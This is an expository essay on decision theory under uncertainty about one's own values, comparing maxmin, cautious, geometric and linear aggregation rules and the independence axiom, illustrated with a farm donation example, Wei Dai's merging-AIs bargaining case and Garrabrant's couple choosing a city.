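The functions φᵢ are concave exactly when the observer prefers risk about what will happen to her over a matching risk about who she is. For the woman with the farm, the corresponding comparison is between uncertainty about who gets the farm and uncertainty about her own values. If she were certain of value 1 and tossed a fair coin to decide who gets the farm, she would have even chances of utility 1 and utility 0.2, and her score would be log 0.6 = −0.51. If she instead gave the farm to the hospital outright, with a credence of one half in each value, she would again have even chances of 1 and 0.2,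 but her score would be ½·log 1 + ½·log 0.2 = −0.80. Under the geometric rule, she therefore minds uncertainty about her values more.

One difficulty in carrying the axioms over from people to values is that the observer has preferences between different gambles over who she will be, whereas the woman never gets to choose her credences. She could still say which credences she would prefer, but nothing she does with the farm would show whether those preferences satisfy the axioms.

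### The least favourable of several utility functions

Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, studied preferences of the same kind as the maximin rule. The value of a lottery L is

V(L) = min E_v(L), taken over all v in a set W,

where E_v(L) is the expected utility of L under the utility function v. He gives necessary and sufficient conditions for preferences to have this form. Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, restates them as five axioms:

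1. Preferences are complete and transitive.
2. Preferences are continuous, in the sense that the lotteries at least as good as a given one form a closed set, and so do the lotteries at most as good.
3. Preferences are quasi-concave.
4. Some sure outcome is at least as good as every lottery.
5. Mixing the same share of this best outcome into two lotteries never changes how they rank.

The utility functions in W all give the best outcome utility 1.

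The farm example as it stands doesn't satisfy the fourth axiom, because under the maximin rule the fair coin is better than either gift. It satisfies the axiom if we add an outcome C that serves both values fully, and so has utility 1 under both. For example, a donor might offer to build the hospital elsewhere if the farm goes to the reserve.

The fifth axiom keeps only part of independence. Mixing an equal share of C into a lottery turns an expected utility of e into ½e + ½, whichever value she uses. The lower of the two expected utilities therefore remains the lower, and lotteries keep their order. Mixing in an equal share of A also halves the expected utility, but then adds 0.5 under value 1 and only 0.1 under value 2. Under the maximin rule, A and B are equally good when given outright, at 0.2 each. If she mixes an equal share of A into both, A is unchanged, but B becomes a fair coin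 toss between A and B, which is worth 0.6.

Maccheroni interprets a conservative agent as one who has no clear evaluation of the outcomes and acts as if she considered many expected utilities and took the lowest.

Cerreia-Vioglio showed that a form of this interpretation is available for nearly all quasi-concave preferences. His theorem for finitely many outcomes needs only three axioms:

1. Preferences are complete and transitive.
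2. Along the segment between any two lotteries, the mixtures at least as good as a given lottery form a closed set, and so do the mixtures at most as good.
3. If two lotteries are equally good, every mixture of them is at least as good as they are.

The second axiom is stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. For example, it excludes an agent who cares only that the reserve has some chance of getting the farm. Given the other two axioms, the third is equivalent to quasi-concavity.

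Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function U, with certain regularity properties, such that the value of a lottery is

V(L) = inf U(E_v(L), v), taken over all utility functions v.

Here "inf" is the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum if one exists. All the utility functions assign utility 1 to the same fixed outcome, and U never decreases when the expected utility E_v(L) rises. U puts the different expected utilities on a common scale and determines which utility functions matter. If U is infinite for some v, that v never gives the lowest value, so it has no influence. If U is infinite for all but one v, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Maccheroni's preferences are the case in which U(t, v) equals t for the functions in W and is infinite for all others.

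The proof takes any utility function V that represents the preferences and constructs U from it. U(t, v) is the highest value (strictly, the least upper bound) that V gives to any lottery whose expected utility under v is at most t. To see why the formula then returns V, consider a lottery L.

1. For every v, L is itself one of the lotteries whose expected utility under v is at most E_v(L). So U(E_v(L), v) is never below V(L).
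2. By quasi-concavity, the lotteries better than L form a convex set, and L lies outside it. In the probability triangle, one can therefore draw a straight line through L with all the better lotteries on one side.
3. That line is an indifference line of some expected utility maximiser. Under her utility function v, every lottery better than L has a higher expected utility than L. No lottery with expected utility at most E_v(L) is better than L, so U(E_v(L), v) equals V(L).

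The lowest of these numbers is therefore V(L). Where the indifference curve is smooth, the line is its tangent, and the utility function in the third step is Machina's local utility function at L. The theorem's utility functions are thus the slopes of a curved preference at different points.

Cerreia-Vioglio suggests three things such an agent might be unsure about: the value of outcomes, her future tastes, or her degree of risk aversion. His example of the first is an environmental policy whose effects are well understood but whose economic value is unclear.

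For future tastes, he considers an agent who chooses a menu of lotteries now and picks a lottery from it later. If the menu contains all mixtures of its members, its value under the least favourable taste is the same whether the agent picks a lottery before learning her taste or learns her taste first and picks the best lottery for it. Suppose the woman follows the maximin rule and her menu contains all lotteries over A and B. If she picks first, the fair coin guarantees her an expected utility of 0.6. If she learns her taste first and it is one of the two values, she can get 1 by choosing the gift that value favours. But W also contains the averages of the two values, and under their equal average every lottery on the menu has expected utility 0.6. The least favourable taste is therefore a compromise between the values, although she started out unsure which of them was right.

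### Caution about gambles for money

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, developed a special case for lotteries over sums of money. The certainty effect is the tendency to favor risk-free options, which also appears in the Allais choices. Their axioms are:

1. Preferences are complete and transitive.
2. Preferences are continuous, in the same sense as in Maccheroni's theorem.
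3. More money for certain is better than less.
4. Negative certainty independence: if a lottery L is at least as good as a certain sum x, then pL + (1−p)M is at least as good as px + (1−p)M, for every lottery M and every p.

The fourth axiom lets an agent violate independence in only one direction. When a gamble and a sure sum are each mixed with the same third lottery, her preference may switch from the sum to the gamble, but not from the gamble to the sum.

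Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if they are represented by a continuous function

V(L) = inf v⁻¹(E_v(L)), taken over all v in a set W

of continuous, strictly increasing utility functions. The quantity v⁻¹(E_v(L)) is the certainty equivalent of L under v, which is the certain sum that v ranks equal to the lottery. An agent might think that an even chance of $0 or $10,000 is worth somewhere between $3,500 and $4,500 to her, and refuse to pay more than $3,500 for it. A certain sum has the same certainty equivalent under every function, so caution lowers the value of gambles only.

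Two utility functions are enough to produce the effect. The paper's example uses −exp(−0.0002x) and x^0.8. An 80% chance of $4,000 is worth $2,904 under the exponential function and more under the power function. The agent uses the lower value, so it prefers $3,000 for certain. When both chances are a quarter as large, the power function gives the lower values. A 20% chance of $4,000 is worth $535 and a 25% chance of $3,000 is worth $530, so the agent prefers the riskier gamble.

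This agent can also strictly prefer mixing. It values a 10% chance of $50,000 at about $527, because the exponential function assigns nearly the same utility to all very large prizes. A fair coin toss between that gamble and the 20% chance of $4,000 has a certainty equivalent of about $555 under the exponential function and a far higher one under the power function. The agent therefore values the toss at about $555, more than either gamble. Mixing helps because the two gambles have their lower certainty equivalents under different utility functions.

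Negative certainty independence implies quasi-concavity, but it never allows a toss between two sure outcomes to be preferred to both. The axiom still requires that mixing the same share of a third lottery into two sure outcomes preserve their ranking, which is enough to rule out a strict preference for the toss. The woman with the farm therefore could not satisfy the axiom and prefer the coin toss. In the cautious model, all the utility functions rank sure sums of money the same way and differ only in their attitude to risk. Her two values rank the sure outcomes differently, which Maccheroni's model and the general theorem allow but the cautious model does not.

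A later paper, *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022), attributes two more findings, loss aversion and the endowment effect, to caution combined with uncertainty about which utility function to use. In the endowment effect, people demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to acquire it.

### Geometric rationality

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has proposed a definition of rationality based on the geometric rule. A preference ordering over lotteries is geometrically rational if there is some probability distribution P over utility functions with values between 0 and 1 such that the agent ranks every lottery L by

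G(L) = exp( Σ P(u)·log E_u(L) ).

This is the geometric mean, weighted by P, of the expected utilities. It averages arithmetically over outcomes first and then geometrically over utility functions, so the logarithm is applied to expected utilities, which breaks independence. An expected utility maximiser with bounded utilities is also geometrically rational, since P can give probability 1 to a single function. Garrabrant presents the definition as provisional. He defends giving up independence with the case of a married couple who want to treat each other fairly, and thinks a single person can reasonably treat her own conflicting preferences the same way.

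In Grant and colleagues' terms, G applies the same function φ, the logarithm, to every hypothesis. A weighted geometric mean is a concave function of the numbers it combines, so geometrically rational preferences have a concave utility function. They are therefore quasi-concave, though not all quasi-concave preferences have a concave utility function. The preferences also depend on where each utility function has its zero, just as Nash's solution to the bargaining problem depends on what each party gets if talks fail.

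The geometric rule can even be written as a minimum of expected utilities. A weighted arithmetic mean is never below the corresponding geometric mean. For any positive numbers a and b with a^0.6 · b^0.4 = 1, therefore,

0.6·a·E₁ + 0.4·b·E₂ ≥ E₁^0.6 · E₂^0.4,

with equality when a·E₁ = b·E₂. The geometric score is thus the lowest of a family of linear scores that weight the two values differently. For the outright gift to the hospital, the lowest comes from a weight of 0.32 on value 1 and 1.05 on value 2, in place of the credences 0.6 and 0.4. On this description the woman is unsure how to trade one value against the other, and uses the weights that are worst for the lottery in front of her.

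Despite the resemblance, this is not one of Maccheroni's preferences. The utility of the best outcome C is 0.6a + 0.4b, which varies within the family, whereas Maccheroni's utility functions all give the best outcome the same utility. The difference affects choices. Suppose D is a worthless outcome in which creditors take the farm. Under the geometric rule, A is as good as a lottery with a 52.5% chance of C and D otherwise. If she mixes each of them half and half with C, A's score rises to 0.82 but the lottery's rises only to 0.76, which violates Maccheroni's fifth axiom. The geometric rule satisfies Cerreia-Vioglio's three axioms, so his general theorem covers it. But Garrabrant defines the rule by a formula, and those three axioms are far too weak to distinguish it from other quasi-concave preferences.

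### What an "as if" theorem establishes

A representation theorem states that an agent's choices fit a certain pattern exactly when a certain formula describes them. It shows that an agent who likes to choose by tossing a coin can have a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries, with an orderly structure. It doesn't show that the utility functions in the formula correspond to anything the agent believes.

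One reason is that the axioms are only about preferences, and different states of mind can produce the same preferences. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove this themselves for the cautious model. Suppose an agent can't compare some lotteries and, when forced to choose between a gamble and a certain sum she can't compare it with, takes the certain sum. Her choices are indistinguishable from those of an agent who had a complete cautious ranking from the start.

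The set of utility functions isn't unique either. Under the maximin rule, an agent with two value hypotheses makes the same choices as one who also considers every average of the two, because adding a function that never gives the lowest value doesn't change the minimum. Credences don't appear in Maccheroni's formula, so no sequence of choices could reveal whether the woman's credence in human welfare is 0.6 or 0.9.

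Cerreia-Vioglio offers a way to extract a set of utility functions from choices. The method starts with the preferences that survive when any third lottery is mixed into both options in any proportion. The utility functions in some set all agree on exactly these comparisons, which the 2015 paper interprets as the ones the agent is confident in making. This interpretation works well for the maximin rule with outcomes A, B, C and D, because the comparisons that survive mixing are those on which value 1 and value 2 agree.

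The method works less well for the geometric rule. The relative weight on value 1 ranges from about 23%, at the outright gift to the hospital, to about 88%, at the outright gift to the reserve. The method recovers only averages of the two values with weights in this range, so it recovers neither value 1 nor value 2, which by assumption are her only hypotheses. A change that raises expected utility by 0.1 under value 1 and lowers it by 0.01 under value 2 counts as an improvement under every recovered function. An observer would conclude that she has no doubts about the change, even though she gives a credence of 0.4 to value 2, under which the change is a loss.

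The mathematics is also not specific to values. In *Convex preferences*, Richter and Rubinstein define convexity for options of any kind, without lotteries, using a set of criteria that each rank the options. Under general conditions, strictly convex preferences can be represented by scoring each option on every criterion and ranking the options by their lowest scores. Their definition includes the standard one for bundles of goods. A shopper who prefers some bread and some wine to a lot of either has preferences of this kind, but that doesn't imply she is unsure whether bread or wine matters.

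The converse inference also fails, because an agent that is uncertain about its values but follows the linear rule never strictly prefers a toss. A preference for mixing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for value uncertainty.

The theorems also don't show that anyone ought to choose this way. Quasi-concavity is one of their premises or follows directly from one, so a person who thinks mixing is irrational will reject that premise. Cerreia-Vioglio argues separately that a preference for randomising can be sensible, using an example he admits is somewhat artificial. In the example, two options are equally good because one is worth a lot whenever the other is worth little. A pessimist expects whichever option she picks outright to be the wrong one. If she tosses a coin instead, she might still get the wrong one, which is no worse than she expected, but she might also get the right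 one.

This argument works only if the pessimist thinks that her choice affects which value is correct. If she has a credence of one half in each value, an option she picks outright is as likely to be the right one as an option picked by the coin. The toss does give her an expected utility of 0.6 whichever value is correct, whereas either gift alone risks a utility of 0.2. But once the coin has landed, the farm goes to either the hospital or the reserve, and that gift again has a utility of 0.2 under one of the two values. The pessimist has to explain why the expected utility before the toss should still count in favour of tossing.

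## Aggregation theorems that bring independence back

The pessimist with the farm cares about each value's expected score before the coin lands. Even if the overall ranking depends only on these two expected scores, there are many ways to combine them. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the overall ranking of lotteries also satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence, it must rank them by a weighted sum of the expected scores. Under a weighted sum, a toss between the two gifts is never better than both gifts.

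### Harsanyi's theorem

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) states Harsanyi's result, which concerns people rather than values, for a group of individuals and a moral observer who ranks social outcomes. If the individuals and the observer all have von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions and a Pareto condition holds, the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. The condition used here is ex ante Pareto, meaning that one lottery is better overall than another if it gives every individual higher expected utility.

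McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, distinguish this result from a second one with equal weights. Equal weights only make sense if the individuals' utilities are on a common scale, which the first result doesn't require. The first result, which allows unequal weights, is the useful one for value hypotheses because an agent may find one value more credible than another.

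### A proof for two value hypotheses

The proof uses the four outcomes of the farm example. A has utilities 1 and 0.2 under the two values, B has 0.2 and 1, C has 1 under both, and D has 0 under both. As before, E₁ and E₂ are a lottery's expected utilities under the two values. Since the woman's overall ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it has its own expected utility function V.

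1. V depends only on E₁ and E₂. Suppose L and M have the same E₁ and the same E₂, but V(L) is greater than V(M). Mix a small share of D into L and the same share of C into M. M now has the higher expected utility under both values, so by ex ante Pareto it is better overall. But if the share is small enough, V still ranks L higher, which is a contradiction.
2. V is a weighted sum. Plot each lottery as a point with coordinates E₁ and E₂. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the segment between their points, and its V is the corresponding average of theirs. V therefore changes at a constant rate along every segment, so its graph is a flat, tilted surface, with the equation V = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + c.
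3. Neither weight is negative. If w₁ were negative, V would rank one lottery below another that has a much lower E₁ and a slightly lower E₂. Both values would prefer the lottery that V ranks lower, contrary to ex ante Pareto.

Setting V(D) = 0 and V(C) = 1 makes c zero and the weights add up to 1. One more fact about the woman's ranking then determines the weights. If she thinks A is exactly as good as a gamble with a 68% chance of C and a 32% chance of D, then w₁ + 0.2w₂ = 0.68, so w₁ is 0.6 and w₂ is 0.4. This is the linear rule with credences of 0.6 and 0.4.

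The proof also gives V for a fair coin toss between A and B. The toss has expected utility 0.6 under both values, and so does a lottery with a 60% chance of C and a 40% chance of D. By step 1 the toss and the lottery are equally good, so V is 0.6 for the toss. If A and B are equally good, each must also have a V of 0.6, so the toss is no better than either of them.

However, independence of the overall ranking is a premise of Harsanyi's theorem, and that premise alone rules out a strict preference for mixing. The theorem adds that the overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of the hypotheses' utilities. The geometric rule satisfies ex ante Pareto, because its score rises whenever both expected utilities rise, and each of its value hypotheses obeys expected utility theory. It violates only the premise about the overall ranking, so a woman who prefers the toss can accept the rest of Harsanyi's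 argument.

*A fungibility theorem*, an online essay, applies a similar result to one agent's own values and concludes that she should maximise the expectation of a linear combination of them. A geometric argument reaches nearly the same conclusion without assuming that her overall preferences satisfy independence. With two values, each available lottery can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its expected scores under those values, and the points form a convex region. If no available lottery is better than L under both values, L lies on the region's edge, and a straight line touches the region there. The slope of that line gives weights for which L has the highest weighted sum.

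But coin tosses pass this test too. If only A and B are available, every lottery over them lies on the line E₁ + E₂ = 1.2, so the lottery that the geometric rule recommends, which gives the hospital a 65% chance, ties with both outright gifts for the highest equally weighted sum. When the woman faces a different set of options, the weights that fit her choice may differ. Ex ante Pareto ensures that any single choice she makes is consistent with maximising some weighted sum, but only independence forces her to use the same weights every time.

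### Riedener's theorem about values

Stefan Riedener applied axioms of this kind to uncertainty about axiologies, which are theories of what is better than what. Suppose each axiology the agent finds credible satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, her ranking of options in light of her uncertainty also satisfies them, and a Pareto condition connects the two levels. Then one option ranks above another in this second ranking exactly when it has the greater expected value across the axiologies. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* calls this view Expectationalism and credits Riedener with a sophisticated axiomatic characterisation of it.

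Riedener also uses the theorem to explain what it means to compare amounts of value between theories. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives an example in which the choice depends on such a comparison. A lottery winner could give her money to an effective malaria charity or to her family. An impartial theory, with credence 0.4, assigns these options 1,000 and 10. A family-centred theory, with credence 0.6, assigns them 40 and 60. The charity has expected value 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the family has 40. Dividing the impartial theory's numbers by 100 does not change how that theory ranks lotteries, and nothing within either theory determines which scale is right. But after the division, the family has the higher expected value, about 36 against 28 for the charity.

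Riedener's approach derives the comparison between values from the overall ranking. If the woman with the farm has a credence of one half in each value, but her choices fit weights of 0.6 and 0.4, then a unit of utility under value 1 matters one and a half times as much to her as a unit under value 2. This works only if a single pair of weights fits all her choices. Under the geometric rule, the relative weights change from one lottery to another, so her choices don't determine a rate of exchange between the values. If she gives up overall independence, she therefore loses this way of making sense of comparisons between them.

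### Whether independence is safer for values than for facts

The Analogical View, as Makins calls it, holds that we should treat moral uncertainty like ordinary uncertainty. Its defenders point out that nobody uses different decision theories for the weather and for elections, so we shouldn't use a separate one for values without a special reason. The timing argument for independence also seems to apply to moral uncertainty, because only one of the two value hypotheses is correct, just as the coin will land on only one side.

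The analogy is weaker than it looks. When the woman is unsure about a fact, such as whether the hospital will go bankrupt, different answers lead to different outcomes, and she can evaluate all of them with one utility function. When she is unsure about values, the hospital gets the farm whichever values are right, and only the evaluation differs. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* stresses that normative uncertainty cannot be formally reduced to the uncertainty in standard choice theory. The geometric rule also shows that the overall ranking can violate independence even when each separate value satisfies it.

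Makins discusses further problems for the Analogical View. One is that some moral views, such as the Ten Commandments, forbid certain acts without assigning utilities to them or ranking options by how far they comply. Another is swamping, in which a theory that the agent thinks almost certainly false can determine her choice if it assigns large enough differences in value. These are objections to the linear rule rather than to independence, but they weaken the claim that value uncertainty is just one more kind of uncertainty.

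Makins's own solution is to ask how much the agent would desire an option, supposing a theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. An agent who can answer this has a single scale of her own, and for her the correct value hypothesis works much like an unknown fact. Overall independence is then about as secure for values as it is for facts, and the Allais choices count against it in both cases. An agent who lacks such a scale and instead treats her values like parties to a negotiation has less reason to accept overall independence. None of these arguments makes the premise *more* secure for values than for facts.

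### Quadratic welfare functions

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, worked out what can replace overall independence if one wants to allow for the economist Peter Diamond's objection that Harsanyi's theorem ignores the fairness of a coin toss. Individuals still maximise expected utility, and the overall ranking is still complete, transitive and continuous. It satisfies a strong Pareto condition, under which a lottery that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone is better overall. Two further axioms take the place of independence:

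- Mixture symmetry, the axiom behind the quadratic functions of Chew and colleagues: if L and M are equally good, then pL + (1−p)M is exactly as good as (1−p)L + pM.
- Randomisation preference: if L and M are equally good overall, but one person strictly prefers L and another strictly prefers M, then a fair coin toss between them is strictly better than either.

Epstein and Segal defend mixture symmetry by arguing that when L and M are equally good overall, the claims of the people who favour L balance the claims of those who favour M. Preferring a 70% chance of L to a 70% chance of M would contradict that judgement.

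They prove that the axioms hold if and only if overall welfare is a quadratic function of the individuals' expected utilities that is strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave. For two values treated alike, one such function is

W = λ(E₁² + E₂²) + 2E₁E₂,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. In the farm example, the outright gift to the hospital scores 0.4 + 1.04λ and the fair toss scores 0.72 + 0.72λ. The toss is ahead by 0.32(1 − λ), and this advantage shrinks to nothing as λ approaches 1, where W becomes the square of E₁ + E₂ and ranks lotteries just as the linear rule does. W goes up with the average of the two expected utilities and down with their variance. The average is 0.6 for both the gift and the toss, but the toss has no variance.

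If λ is 0, W ranks lotteries by the product E₁E₂, which is the geometric rule with equal credences. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the geometric rule violates mixture symmetry. It ranks the outright gift to the hospital equally with a lottery that gives the hospital a 24.4% chance. Under Epstein and Segal's axioms, the best mixture of these two would be an even one, which gives the hospital about a 62% chance. Under the geometric rule, the best lottery gives the hospital a 65% chance.

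Ex ante Pareto is therefore consistent with a strict preference for mixing, at least in a single choice. Over a sequence of choices, a rule with this preference can leave every value with worse expectations. But Epstein and Segal assume that the toss is better and derive the form of the welfare function from that assumption. They assume it because people have competing claims, and the woman with the farm would need a different reason.

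### How other axioms rule out the toss

Dropping independence isn't enough to permit a preference for the toss, because other axioms can also rule it out. McCarthy and colleagues don't require completeness, continuity or independence, either for individuals or for society. They start with a single ranking of how good prospects are for any individual who faces them, and show that it determines a unique social ranking satisfying three axioms related to Pareto and impartiality. This social ranking evaluates a lottery as if one had an equal chance of being each person it affects.

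Suppose we treat the two values as equally important people. Someone with an equal chance of being either one has an even chance of utility 1 or 0.2, both under the outright gift to the hospital and under the fair toss. The toss is therefore exactly as good as the gift, no matter how the individual ranking treats risk.

The axiom responsible is Two-Stage Anonymity, under which people can trade places on one side of a coin toss without making the lottery better or worse. Take a toss that gives the hospital the farm on both heads and tails. If the two values trade places on tails, the reserve gets the farm there, and the lottery becomes the fair toss between A and B. By the axiom, this toss is as good as giving the hospital the farm either way. The axiom has the same effect as independence for this kind of replacement, so a woman who prefers the fair toss has to reject the axiom as well as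 independence. McCarthy and colleagues also show that adding Full Pareto, a version of strong Pareto that covers incomparable options, essentially restores independence in general.

Bradley's *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from axioms he describes as weaker than those of any mainstream theory of rationality. Under one of them, State Dominance, a prospect is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world. Another is that swapping people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Together with a weakened Pareto condition, these axioms imply that the rankings are strongly separable across states, a requirement much like independence.

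State Dominance by itself rules out a strict preference for a toss between equally good gifts. On heads, the toss and the outright gift to the hospital lead to the same outcome. On tails, the toss gives the farm to the reserve, which is just as good. The two options are equally good on each side of the coin, so they are equally good overall. This is a more serious problem for the woman than a violation of independence, because many theories that accept the Allais choices still satisfy State Dominance. Her best reply is that the axiom compares the options on one side of the coin at a time, and so ignores how the chances are divided between her values, which is what she cares about.

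### Mixing as a way out of a cycle

A lottery can be the best choice without being better than the options it combines, if the overall ranking need not be transitive. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, drop both transitivity and independence. They call preferences convex when, for every option, the set of better options and the set of worse options are both convex. This excludes a strict preference for mixing. If a mixture were better than both A and B, then A and B would both be in the set of options worse than the mixture, so by convexity the mixture would be worse than itself.

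In Brandl and Brandt's main example, 100 delegates choose between budget proposals. Seventy prefer A to B, 55 prefer B to C, and 55 prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle in which each proposal loses to another. The same numbers could describe an agent's credences in several value hypotheses. To compare two lotteries, Brandl and Brandt draw an option from each and pick a delegate at random. The better lottery is the one whose option the delegate is more likely to prefer. The lottery with probability 1/6 on A, 1/6 on B and 2/3 on C ties with each of the three proposals, and no proposal or lottery over them beats it. Against A, for example, it wins by 10 votes when C is drawn and loses by 40 when B is drawn, and these cancel out because C is four times as likely as B.

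Brandl and Brandt prove that this is the only method that treats all individuals alike and satisfies two conditions from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting. The first is Pareto optimality, and the second is that the collective ranking of lotteries over a set of options depends only on how individuals rank lotteries over that set. If preferences had to be von Neumann–Morgenstern instead, the conditions could be met only when every individual divides the options into two classes, good and bad.

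The method uses only each hypothesis's ranking of the options. This has the advantage that an agent uncertain about her values never has to compare utilities between hypotheses, but it also means that the method ignores how much is at stake. A hypothesis on which B is slightly worse than A has the same influence as an equally credible one on which B is a catastrophe.

### Merging two agents

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave an example in which two agents that each maximise expected utility can't agree to merge into a third agent that does the same. One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each has utility 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe is turned into its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a destructive war or converting half the universe each.

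They might therefore build a new AI whose utility function is a weighted sum of theirs and give it their resources. But this AI would put all the resources into whichever goal had the higher weighted chance of success, however small the margin. If the chances are known beforehand, the AI whose goal would get nothing has no reason to agree.

Suppose a war would leave each side with a 30% chance of success, and the new AI could achieve either goal for certain. Let w be its weight on paperclips and p the probability that it makes them. Its expected utility is pw + (1−p)(1−w), which is highest at p = 1 if w is above one half and at p = 0 if w is below. In either case, one side would succeed for certain and the other would get nothing, which is worse for the losing side than war. Both sides would accept a fair lottery over war, since it gives each a 50% chance. If w is exactly one half, the new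 AI finds every p equally good. It might toss a coin, but it has no reason to, so neither side can count on it.

The lottery can be uneven. An AI that expected to win a war 70% of the time would insist on at least a 70% chance of winning it.

An obvious reply to Dai is that the two AIs can first toss a coin they both trust, then build an ordinary expected utility maximiser for the winner's goal. Each still has a 50% chance, and the AI they build satisfies independence from the start. This reply seems right, so the merged agent doesn't have to violate independence. The two AIs need a lottery to reach an agreement, but neither prefers the lottery to getting its own way. Independence is violated only if we treat the pair as a single agent with its own preferences before the toss. The woman with the farm can't use this reply, because she is already a single agent before the toss, and if she pays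 to toss the coin, she is the one who prefers tossing it.

### An economy as an optimiser

In *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, Anna Salamon suggests that an economy may be a fairly stable optimiser that violates independence, an idea she credits to Garrabrant. An economy has no fixed utility function, since people with different goals gain and lose money and influence over time. Someone who cares a lot about a certain event may spend money preparing for it, and so have less influence if it doesn't happen. What the economy optimises for if the event doesn't happen therefore depends on whether the event had a chance of happening.

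For example, suppose a plot of land goes to the highest bidder. One resident has 60 coins and wants a park, another has 50 and wants a road, and each will bid everything they have. The town gets a park. Now suppose there is a risk of flooding, so the first resident spends 20 coins on insurance. If there is no flood, the first resident has only 40 coins left to bid, and the town gets a road. The risk of a flood has reversed the choice between park and road when no flood occurs, which independence forbids.

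In Harsanyi's terms, the residents' weights depend on their wealth, which depends on the risks they face. One could object that the two cases without a flood differ, because the first resident has paid for insurance in only one of them. If that payment counts as part of the outcome, the reversal no longer violates independence. The economy also shows no preference for mixing here, since neither resident would rather toss a coin for the land than win it.

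Salamon calls economies only a "maybe-example". She doesn't know of any mathematics that explains how an economy could protect itself against invading armies, thieves or people who would manipulate its central bank. She also doesn't know of any that explains how an expected utility maximiser would keep new goals from taking over parts of its mind, so the two may be equal in this respect.

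## Thought experiments about choosing by coin toss

The appeal of choosing by coin toss comes mostly from cases in which two people want something only one can have. Suppose a planner has one indivisible good and two people who would benefit from it equally. She doesn't mind who gets it, but she thinks it better to toss a fair coin than to give it to either person outright. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, raised this case against Harsanyi's theorem, arguing that the toss gives both people a "fair shake". Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, use the example of a donated kidney and two patients who need it equally and have waited equally long.

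Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother who has one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets the treat but prefers to decide by coin toss, so she violates independence in the same way as the woman with the farm.

The mother also faces a puzzle if the coin lands in her daughter's favour. Her son can point out that she prefers a toss to simply giving his sister the treat, so she ought to toss again. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, answer that a second toss would spoil the fairness of the first. The son would have had a one-half chance of winning the first toss and a one-quarter chance of losing it and winning the second, which gives him three quarters overall and his sister one quarter. A mother who wants to equalise their overall chances therefore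 has a reason to stop after one toss.

Whether the toss is better also depends on how much a chance is worth to the people who get it. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that, given ex ante Pareto and two people with the same attitude to risk, the toss is better exactly when the planner is more averse to inequality than the two people are to risk. Suppose the good is $100 for either Ann or Bob, and each values a half chance of it at $50. If the planner thinks giving the $100 outright to one of them is only as good as giving each $40, she should toss the coin, which is as good as giving each $50. But if Ann and Bob dislike risk so much that they value a half chance at $30, the toss is only as good as giving each $30, so it is worse than the outright gift.

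Value hypotheses that satisfy expected utility theory resemble Ann and Bob in the $50 case, because a half chance of an outcome always adds half its utility. An agent with any aversion to unequal expected utilities will then favour the toss. For example, under the geometric rule with equal credences, the outright gift to the hospital, with utilities 1 and 0.2, is as good as an option with utility 0.45 under both values. The fair coin toss has an expected utility of 0.6 under both.

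### Alice, Bob and the job in California

Garrabrant's married couple, Alice and Bob, have to decide where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would move to Boston if these were the only options. But Bob may get a job offer in California, which he would like much better than either city and which Alice finds about as good as Boston. They think the offer has an 80% chance of coming and would certainly accept it. If it doesn't come, they plan to move to Atlanta, reasoning that Bob's preferences already do very well in expectation, so Alice should have her way in the remaining 20% of cases.

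Garrabrant gives no utilities, so the ones below are illustrative. They fit his story if the couple rank lotteries by the product of their expected utilities, which gives the same ranking as the geometric rule with equal weights.

| | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| California | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.252 |
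| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.230 |

Without California, the couple prefer Boston to Atlanta. Independence requires them to keep this preference when both options include an 80% chance of California, but they then prefer Atlanta. This happens because they rank options by the product of their expected utilities, which depends on proportional changes. If they can't go to California, choosing Atlanta over Boston doubles Alice's utility but cuts Bob's to a third. With an 80% chance of California, the same switch raises Alice's expected utility by a fifth and lowers Bob's by only about 9%. The reversal occurs whenever the chance of California is above 25%.

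A reversal of this kind doesn't by itself involve a preference for mixing, as the Allais choices showed. But this couple have one too. Suppose California is not an option and they move to Atlanta with probability a and to Boston otherwise. Bob's expected utility is 0.6 − 0.4a and Alice's is 0.25 + 0.25a, so the product is

0.15 + 0.05a − 0.1a².

The product is highest at a = 0.25, where Bob has 0.5, Alice has 0.3125 and the product is about 0.156. A 25% chance of Atlanta is therefore better than choosing either city for certain.

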